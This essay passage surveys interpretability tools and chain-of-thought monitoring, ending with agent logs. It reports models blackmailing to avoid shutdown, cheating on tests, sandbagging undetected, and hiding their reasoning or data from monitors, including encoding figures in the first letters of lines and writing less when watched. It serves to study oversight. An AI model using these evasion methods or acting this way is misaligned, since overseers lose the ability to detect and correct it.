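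A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The first half converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activations. Training minimises

reconstruction error + penalty × sum of the feature strengths

The penalty encourages the autoencoder to describe each set of activations with only a few features.

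This works well if a model represents each concept as a direction and uses few concepts at a time. But the features that emerge also depend on the researchers' choices. In the earlier example, two activations represent dogs as (1, 0) and Paris as (−0.5, 0.87), so a text about dogs in Paris produces (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can reconstruct this from the dog and Paris features at a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. If it has room for another feature that points along (0.5, 0.87), it can use that feature alone, for a total of 1. When texts about dogs in Paris are common enough, the penalty favours the combined feature. Researchers might therefore find separate features for "dogs" and "Paris", or a single feature for "dogs in Paris", in the same model, depending on the texts they used and how many features they allowed.

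The features come without names, so researchers label each one from the texts that activate it most strongly, much as Transluce labelled the positions in Llama. Amodei gives subtle examples that Anthropic found this way, such as literal or figurative hedging or hesitating, and musical genres that express discontent. A label may fit the texts that activate a feature most strongly but not those that activate it more weakly.

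Sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model, but a developer who already knows what to look for can train a probe directly on labelled examples. Google's Gemini probes read the model's activations without first converting them into features.

### Testing whether the model uses what a probe tracks

An engine's casing gets hot when the engine runs, so engineers could use a thermometer on the casing to tell whether the engine is running. But cooling the casing would not stop the engine. Similarly, a probe can track something that accompanies the model's reasoning but plays no part in it. Researchers can test for this by running the same input again with altered activations.

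One method is to remove whatever the probe detects. For the activations (0.8, −0.2, 1.1), the weighted sum before the offset was 2.9, and the squares of the weights in w add up to 5.25. Subtracting 2.9 ÷ 5.25 ≈ 0.55 times w from the activations leaves about (0.25, −0.48, 0.00). The weighted sum is now zero, so the score equals the offset, −2.0, and the probability falls from 0.71 to 0.12. The researchers then run the later layers on the altered activations.

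To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can alter the model's activations to change the probe's reading. Because they calculate the alteration to change that reading, only the model's behaviour counts as evidence. If the model's answer changes, the model may have used the information, or the alteration may have disrupted something else. Researchers can check for disruption by making an equally large change in a random direction. If the original alteration doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the information, or it may have had another copy.

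Researchers can also add a direction to the activations. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and Amodei recounts that the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature affected what the model wrote, but not that it represented only the bridge. Amplifying a feature for San Francisco or suspension bridges might also have produced many sentences about the Golden Gate.

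In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built an instrument that starts from a model's output instead of from labels. They calculated how a small change in each activation would affect the model's tendency to say each word in its vocabulary, at that point or later in the text. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03, that activation gets an entry of 3 for "spider". Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gave each word its own direction at each layer. They call the instrument the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. To read a set of activations, they list the words whose directions match it best.

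The lens needs no labelled examples, so it inherits no labelling errors. Its readings are also roughly defined, since a strong reading for "spider" means that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output "spider". It is harder to tell whether the model also uses the "spider" direction to reason about spiders.

The researchers tested this with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" never appears in the prompt or the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component and changed nothing else, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Over 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such replacements produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

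Exchanging the animals worked at earlier layers than exchanging the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This supports the view that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. If exchanging the animals had instead changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

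Gurnee and colleagues also built more conventional probes for the hidden steps by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied the same thing. They split each probe's direction into a part that matched a combination of word directions and a remainder, and repeated the exchange with each part on 90 prompts:

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
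| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the probe that matched word directions | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the word directions held fixed | 6% |

The part that matched word directions usually made up only 10–15% of the probe's variance but had most of its effect. This is a reason to be cautious about probes in general, because most of what the conventional probe detected was real information about the hidden step that the model hardly used to reach its answer.

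Whether the model uses the information in a reading also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens for both tasks, so the reading alone could not have shown which answer depended on that component.

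The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model broke lines of text at a consistent width, it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the numbers' directions didn't change where the lines broke. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might also miss a sufficiently practised bad habit.

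They still found it useful for investigating worrying behaviour. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The words "leverage", "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional" all appeared in the lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 normal runs. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This suggests that recognising the scenario as artificial was one reason the model behaved well, though evidently not the main one.

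The word "fake" also appeared when another Claude model invented a software bug that it planned to report as real, and when a third correctly suspected that someone had fabricated its search results. Across the three cases, "fake" referred first to the model's whole situation, then to the model's own dishonesty, and then to someone else's. A researcher has to read the surrounding text and decide what was fake before the word in the lens means much, whereas a reading of 245 bar means the same pressure on every flight.

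A fairer test of the lens is to apply it to models with a known fault, which is the closest the study comes to calibrating a gauge with a known weight. The researchers used a model that others had secretly trained to please the scoring systems used in AI training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the systems supposedly liked it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared for a comparison model without the fault.

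A second planted fault produced a less clear result. Developers had shown a model documents about cheating on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where it learned to cheat. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" became common in the lens after the documents alone. The reading would be the same whether the documents gave the model an intention to deceive or only made it more likely to represent the subject of deception when it saw a programming task.

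### Instruments for satellites and aircraft

Two aerospace studies from 2026 apply these methods to networks whose inputs engineers already understand, so the studies allow an unusually direct comparison between telemetry and interpretability.

The first concerns reaction wheels, spinning wheels that turn a satellite when they speed up or slow down. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, used data from four wheels on a European Space Agency mission. Each wheel had four telemetry channels, with data such as motor, rotation and temperature readings. They trained a network to compress 16 successive readings from all 16 channels into 256 activations and then reconstruct the readings. Because the network was trained only on normal data, it reconstructed abnormal data badly, and a large error set off an alarm.

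An alarm of this kind gives no hint of what is wrong, so the researchers built an instrument to read the network's activations. It first reduces them to 50 numbers and sorts these into 50 clusters. The researchers then counted how often each type of fault fell into each cluster. Suppose 70% of the examples in one cluster were constant offsets, against 20% in another. If a new set of activations belongs 90% to the first cluster and 10% to the second, the estimated probability of an offset is

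(0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.65

The labels were excellent because the researchers had created the faults themselves, by adding noise, offsets, sudden spikes and other disturbances to normal telemetry. They knew exactly what was wrong and, in one version of the test, which wheel was affected. The alarm was almost perfect on these artificial faults. The readings from the activations were good at identifying the type of fault when it affected every channel, less good when it affected one wheel, and poor at identifying the wheel. For several types of fault, they tended to indicate the first wheel regardless of which one was faulty.

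Capelli and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the network and present finding such biases as an advantage of their method. That is plausible, but the bias could also have arisen when they compressed and sorted the activations, and they didn't alter the activations to see which explanation was right. The method classified the one real fault they tested as an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry. Engineers could check this reading against 16 channels whose meaning they already knew, but developers have no equivalent channels for checking a deception probe.

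The second study is about a camera system that helps an aircraft land by locating the corners of the runway. Guidance from the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls for monitoring such a system's internal picture of its situation as well as its inputs and outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and computes 384 activations for each patch. They found 512 features, of which only eight per patch were enough to reconstruct the activations well.

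The researchers used runway pictures from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps, to decide which features represented the runway and which merely reflected the style of the image. A feature active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches from the four sources probably represents something they share, while one active in 30%, 5%, 3% and 2% probably represents the look of the first source. They measured this variation, called the more consistent half of the features "contentful", and checked a few of them by eye. They note that if all four sources had clear skies, a feature for clear skies would wrongly count as contentful.

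They had deliberately made the last stage of the network very simple so they could calculate how much each feature contributed to the estimated position of the corners. About 82% of the contribution came from contentful features. In a second network, which had no earlier training on other images, the figure was 80%, but the errors were much larger, averaging 7.4 pixels against 4.4, so relying on the right kind of feature evidently didn't ensure accuracy.

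The researchers also built a monitor, essentially a probe that checks which features are active, to reject images in which the network had not found enough of a runway. Using only 34 of the 512 features, it scored a random image with a runway higher than a random image without one about 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops from the same pictures that left out all four of the runway's corners, so the monitor had to detect a missing runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has misjudged one in fog. Aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and a monitor that ranks about 4% of pairs wrongly is far from enough on its own to show that a system meets that target.

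Valentin and colleagues leave it to future work to remove individual features and measure the effect. Still, their design suggests that planning for readings when building the network, as rocket engineers do, could make them easier to interpret. This may be much harder for a general chatbot than for a landing system, which mainly has to find a runway, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot ought to represent.

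### How reliable the instruments might become

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Part of his evidence is an exercise in which one team secretly put a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He would "bet strongly" on reaching the MRI stage within five to ten years of his essay, and he gives Anthropic a nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but his main worry is that powerful AI will arrive first.

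Neel Nanda worked on the Gemini study, which makes no forecast and is much more cautious about what its instruments can do. The study recommends adding probes to other monitors because they take little compute. It also concludes that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and cites work suggesting that stopping such attackers may be impossible.

These positions are partly compatible, because a hospital scanner is used to diagnose faults and a burglar alarm to detect intruders. A tumour doesn't change its shape to fool a scanner, but an attacker can rephrase a request until the probe's score falls below the threshold. Amodei's comparison with medicine is apt if a model's faults are like tumours in this respect, but less apt if training rewards the model for producing activations that look harmless.

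Anthropic's goal for 2027 will also be difficult to check. Researchers can count how many planted faults an instrument finds, as they did in the exercise Amodei describes. But to know whether it detects most of the faults that arise naturally, they would need to know how many it missed.

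## Chain of thought as a record of reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is already in ordinary language, whereas researchers have to work out what a probe's score or a feature's direction represents. If a model asked to fix a program writes "Let's hack" and then rewrites the tests, a supervisor who knows nothing about activations can see what is wrong.

### A meaning that comes with the words

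The words in a chain of thought have ordinary meanings that predate the model, so people can read them directly, whereas a count of 2,867 from a pressure sensor can't be interpreted without the file that describes it. But a sentence can be easy to understand and still misdescribe the computation behind an answer, just as a broken gauge can clearly display "245 bar" when the pressure is something else.

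Suppose a model compares two job applicants and writes, "Anna has more experience than Ben, so I'll recommend her." It may have chosen Anna for that reason, or it may have favoured her because of her name and then written a respectable reason. The sentence would be the same either way. An employer could find out more by rerunning the comparison with the names swapped. If the model still recommends Anna, and writes that her enthusiasm matters more than Ben's experience, then the name affected the choice and the model never mentioned it.

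According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Turpin and others built groups of similar questions in 2023 that differed in one biasing feature, which changed the models' answers without appearing in the chains of thought. The question evidently also affected the answer by a route that bypassed the text. This contradicts the simplest view, in which the question determines the text and the text alone determines the answer. A model may still rely partly on its written reasoning.

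Many researchers assume a closer connection. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous: 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, and 16 of 42 on medicine.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it states what produced the answer. It is monitorable to the degree that an observer can use it to predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating.

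*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives an example of text that is monitorable but unfaithful. A model receives a maths problem that is too hard for it, along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later writes out 16 plus 7, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, so it misstated where the sum came from. But a reader can still tell that it didn't solve the original problem.

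A model could also record its reasoning faithfully in a shorthand of its own, but the record would be useless to a monitor that couldn't read it.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores both, and the researchers checked its scoring on chains of thought they had deliberately degraded. Leading models scored well on both when tested on difficult benchmarks.

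High coverage shows that the text contains enough reasoning to reach the answer, but not that the model reached it that way. The biased recruiter would score well, because Anna's greater experience is a good reason to recommend her. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests against models that deliberately evade a monitor.

### Why models write useful text at all

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons, necessity and propensity, to expect chain-of-thought text to be informative. The difference between them explains much of the later evidence.

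Necessity applies when a model can't complete a task without writing. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through its layers in one direction. Information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes, because it reads each token before choosing the next. If each of Llama 3.1-8B's 32 layers can carry out one step of an argument, the model can manage at most 32 steps in a row before it has to write something. An argument of 100 steps would take four passes through the layers, with an intermediate result written down after each of the first three. The text serves as working memory, like the paper people use for long multiplication.

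Propensity applies when a model could manage without the text but tends to write its reasoning anyway.

| | Necessity | Propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Those with many dependent steps, such as planning sabotage while avoiding detection | Simpler ones, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion |
| What could weaken it | Models that can reason further without text | Training or instructions that discourage the model from writing certain things |

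Necessity offers the firmer guarantee, but it guarantees only that information the model needs is somewhere in the text, not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write intelligibly because those models learned from human writing. The text might also contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, if the model can do the incriminating part in its activations. And some harmful acts need hardly any reasoning; for example, an agent with access to a company's backups could delete them with a single command.

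Chains of thought have already revealed models cheating, manipulating data or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so, which they could lose more easily.

### Hints that a model uses but doesn't mention

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or a snippet of code that appeared to belong to the program grading the answers. If the model got a question wrong without the clue and right with it, the researchers assumed the clue had caused the change and checked whether the model had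 mentioned it.

According to METR, the model mentioned the clue 60% of the time when it was somebody's opinion, but never when it was the grading code. This is worrying because using the grading code is cheating, which is the most important thing for a monitor to find.

METR also found a flaw in the design. It gave the same model 198 questions twice, with no clues either time. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong at first, it got 16 (31%) right on the second attempt. A model that improves by luck hasn't used a clue, so it has none to mention. Chen and others at Anthropic corrected for guessing in a 2025 follow-up study, assuming that the model was equally likely to guess any option. But a model that has correctly ruled out two of four options will guess right half the time. The results were also sensitive to small changes in how METR presented the clues.

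*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the text is unfaithful, even if the hint changed the answer, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step explanation. This is a fair defence of an incomplete account, but it is less helpful for monitoring, which requires the missing detail whether or not the omission was misleading.

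Reasoning models seem to reveal more than ordinary chatbots do when asked to think aloud. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher for monitorability than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the cue was unethically obtained information. With the Stanford professor cue, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% and the ordinary model Qwen 2.5 72B scored 43.9%. Korbak and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Developers train ordinary models to make everything they write look helpful and harmless, but they reward reasoning models mainly for the final result, so there is less pressure to make the text before it look good.

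### METR's harder clues

A model needs to write almost nothing to use a clue that gives the answer as A. If chains of thought reveal more when the model needs them to reach an answer, they should reveal more when the clues are harder to work out. METR tested this in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a model from the Qwen family.

To prevent lucky guesses, METR used maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder clues, two colleagues discuss a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and one says that the solution plus four is the "target answer". The solution is 11, from three inches eaten and eight left, so the clue points to 15.

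METR then asked each model to solve the clues with no written reasoning. It classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. Even in those three, the model might have really solved the problem.

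These figures use a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the story about the dream counts as faithful because the arithmetic is visible. When METR counted a response as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. METR's results therefore measure something more useful for monitoring, rather than contradicting Anthropic's.

METR also built a detector, a language model that read the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Surprisingly, it caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial. A model that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without doing much mathematics looks suspicious whatever else it writes.

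This detector is about 26 times as likely to raise an alarm when the model used a clue as when it didn't (99.3 ÷ 3.8). An alarm is therefore strong evidence in an investigation, but as with probes, most alarms would be false if clues were rare.

To see whether models could hide their reasoning, expert prompters at the security company Gray Swan spent 119 hours writing instructions designed to defeat the detector. In one, they told the model to think like a caveman and to "feel" its answers from trees and stars. The model wrote false stories about counting stars, but its calculations still appeared in the text. The prompters couldn't produce runs that the detector missed, partly because the strange writing was itself a sign of evasion.

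METR acknowledges limits to these results. It told the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The runs with and without clues also used different problems and prompts, so the detector may have picked up differences that wouldn't exist in ordinary use. And prompting shows only what models do when asked to hide their reasoning, not what they might learn through training.

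### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025 Guan and others at OpenAI published a broader set of tests. One model performs a task, and another model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its latest flagship model, describes three kinds of test:

- Intervention: researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
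- Process: they set a problem that has few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome: they pick a property they can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask the monitor to predict it.

The score combines the share of positive cases that the monitor catches with the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. In its basic form, it multiplies the two. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores

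0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

A monitor that flags everything catches every case but clears none, so it scores zero.

In the tests, monitors given a model's chain of thought did much better than monitors given only its actions and final answers, and longer chains generally made monitoring easier. OpenAI later released data and code so that other developers could run many of the same tests. It also added results to its published safety reports on several older models. In early 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

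### Astra's shorter and more obedient text

OpenAI was much less reassuring when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The size and direction of the change depended on what the monitor could read:

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
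|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long texts |
| Actions and final answers | Higher |
| Chain of thought and actions | Generally lower |

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared texts of equal length, the gap closed in several tests. The drop still matters in practice, because a monitor has to work with whatever Astra writes.

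Two gaps remained even in long texts. In one, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of it. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often than Sol's did, and more openly than Astra's own chain of thought did.

The improvement in monitoring actions is also less comforting than it looks. In one test, OpenAI told the models to slip confidential figures into a document without being caught. Sol used subtle methods, such as spelling out the information with the first letters of lines. Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous coded comments. Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding the figures, not because it had less intention to hide them.

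OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. Low controllability is desirable because a model that can't shape its chain of thought on request probably can't disguise it. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared ones of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

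For one question, models had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" but were instructed to think about anything else. The older models discussed the instruction in their chains of thought, then named William Clark there anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly. As recently as November 2025, Tomek Korbak counted models' difficulty in suppressing information among the reasons for optimism, according to the summary of his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025).

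Recalling a fact, as in the white horse example, takes little reasoning. But Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the maths problems it can solve this way may take a person about ten times as long as those earlier models could solve, though the institute cautions that some of the problems may have leaked into Astra's training data. If the estimate is right, Astra needs to write out its reasoning for considerably fewer tasks than earlier models did.

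OpenAI then tested deliberate evasion. It told Astra to do an ordinary coding job while secretly carrying out an act of sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also checked its actions, although it sometimes kept OpenAI's working system from raising the most urgent kind of alarm. When OpenAI told it to fail tests on purpose, Astra could do so undetected, even by monitors built to look for that behavior. Merely learning that a monitor would read its text sometimes led Astra to write less.

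OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this doesn't follow, because somebody plotting a revolution can usefully write train times in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as he never writes down what the trains are for. Mowshowitz is right that a task may require written reasoning without requiring any of it to be incriminating. It is unclear how often that happens in practice, because a monitor that also sees the model's actions may recognise the purpose of the written reasoning.

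### A dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the drop to a jump in Astra's intelligence. It is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the chains of thought, and quite confident that changes in the network's architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. But it found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task), which hadn't happened with its previous models.

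Astra's architecture attracted more attention. It uses recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, in which the network processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. If Llama ran its 32 layers twice for each token, it could carry out 64 successive steps before writing anything, so fewer tasks would require it to write out its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further.

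Mowshowitz doubts that greater intelligence explains the whole drop in monitorability, which was larger than earlier trends would suggest. He mentions other possible causes, including accidental pressure during training and the growing number of documents about AI monitoring in training data. He adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong. A company can reverse a training mistake, but if monitorability falls simply because models get better, it will keep falling.

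OpenAI qualifies its findings by noting that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from monitors that read its chains of thought. Similarly, on Apollo 13, a match between Houston's figure and the astronaut's gauge would have confirmed little if both came from the same sensor. Counts of Astra's actions are less vulnerable to this problem.

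### When training changes the instrument

The fourth condition for a sensor's reading to have a known physical meaning was that the reading should not affect what it measures. Unlike a combustion chamber, which doesn't adapt to its pressure gauge, a model can adapt to whatever its developers reward.

Suppose developers train a model to repair programs and give it a reward of 1 whenever the program passes its tests. They also have a monitor read the chain of thought and subtract 1 if the model writes about cheating. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and cheating always works:

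| What the model does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If it penalises cheating that a monitor finds in the chain of thought, the model gets the most reward by cheating without mentioning it, so the chain of thought looks better but the model still cheats. Baker and others at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor reading chains of thought was very good at catching models that cheated on coding tests, but when training penalised what the monitor caught, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

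The outcome could change if the cheat needed so much planning that silent attempts worked only 30% of the time. Those attempts would then earn an average reward of 0.3, and honesty would earn more. METR mentions this as a question worth studying, since the pressure might have a different effect on behaviour complex enough to require text. The answer would also change as models learned to do more without writing.

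Developers can apply such pressure without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways:

- Rewarding short chains of thought can lead a model to skip important steps.
- Training a model to give attractive final answers can affect its reasoning too, because the same weights produce both.
- If people who rate answers also see the reasoning, their ratings may reward reasoning that looks nice.
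- If developers use a monitor to find and remove opportunities for cheating, the cheating that survives is more likely to be the kind that the monitor misses.

### Keeping graders away from the text

OpenAI's stated practice is to keep chains of thought away from automated graders, the models or programs that score attempts during reinforcement learning. But after building a system to detect exposure of chains of thought to graders, it scanned its earlier training and found that this had happened with several models, though not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

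OpenAI showed its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, before publishing it. Redwood largely agreed with the analysis in its review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got a similar monitorability score.

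This evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could still matter. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of training attempts. Redwood Research imagines that the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those and that the grader marked it down each time. The share of all attempts involved would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. Over a very long training run, that might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the subject. OpenAI's monitorability score would hardly change, because its tests look for other things. Redwood considered it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed evidence of this or anything similarly worrying. It also thought that a model which had learned this silence would probably still reveal itself in its chain of thought if it tried to do something damaging.

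Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several. The largest exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of this type in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. Mowshowitz speculates that these errors explain why Claude models used to have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did.

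Redwood cautions against concentrating only on graders. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text that older models wrote, so a new model may pick up undesirable behavior from an older one. Training on final answers may also have a larger effect than a small amount of accidental grading.

Since Astra, OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It hasn't published the limit. It is also studying alternatives, including monitors that read activations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because one company's restraint won't bind its competitors. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

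Korbak and colleagues think that some forms of training directly on a model's reasoning might make the model substantially safer. They would let a developer accept slightly less monitorable reasoning text in exchange for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. This trade is hard to judge because developers assess behaviour partly by reading that text.

### Four conditions applied to a chain of thought

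A pressure gauge measures a quantity that people can define without the gauge. People can likewise define whether a model used a clue or tampered with a test without referring to its chain of thought. But they have not yet agreed on a definition of what a model "really thought" apart from the words it writes and the behaviour that follows.

Researchers can partly calibrate chain of thought. A planted clue serves the same purpose as the known weight on a piston, because researchers know the cause and can see whether it appears in the text. METR points out that when researchers can easily find out what a model was doing, they have little need for its chain of thought, so they calibrate the instrument on the cases where it is least useful. A calibration may also not apply to later models. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its contemporaries are of little help in interpreting Astra's chain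 of thought.

Chains of thought come closer to having a physical model than most probes do. Researchers know that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, and they can estimate that length from the network's depth. They can't derive what the text will contain, but they can test a sentence by altering it and letting the model continue. If the recruiter still recommends Anna after someone deletes the remark about her experience, the recommendation didn't depend on that remark.

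The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Engineers can tolerate a sensor that controls a valve because they know how the sensor affects the valve. Developers can check whether they let a grader read the chain of thought, but they can't trace all the indirect effects of training. Information about a monitor was also sometimes enough to change what Astra wrote.

These weaknesses affect one use of a chain of thought much more than another. Suppose a developer thinks a run is as likely to involve cheating as not, and that a model writes about cheating in 1% of honest runs, perhaps because it considers the idea and rejects it. Bayes' theorem gives these results for a candid model and a more reticent one:

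| Share of cheating runs in which the model writes about cheating | Probability of cheating if it does | Probability of cheating if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | 29% |
| 10% | 91% | 48% |

If a model rarely admits to a problem in its chain of thought, an admission is still strong evidence of the problem, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that the problem is absent. Chains of thought can therefore help people explain a failure they already know about, even when they are no longer good evidence that nothing is wrong. They helped the investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face in this way.

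## Logs of actions and what investigators could establish from them in 2026

Logs are more like telemetry than activations or chains of thought are, in that people decide beforehand what each entry will mean. A programmer wrote the code that adds "file deleted" to a log whenever a computer deletes a file, whereas nobody gave a meaning to the 2,305th activation in a layer of Llama. Some entries follow public standards. A web server records 404 when it can't find a page, whichever program requested it.

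### What an agent's log holds

An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. The model produces only text, so when it writes a command to delete a file, the software runs the command and returns the result as more text. The agent's log records the instructions given to the agent, followed by the text that passes between the model and the software. Other computers keep logs too, including the servers the agent contacts and the network equipment that carries its requests.

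These entries record only what passes between the model and everything else, so they leave out the model's reasons. Developers often store the chain of thought with them, and together they form a transcript. Unlike a logged command, which is software's record of an event, the chain of thought is the model's own text and may not faithfully reflect its reasoning.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to free 30 gigabytes on its server without deleting any current backups. Tuesday's log contains four actions:

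| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
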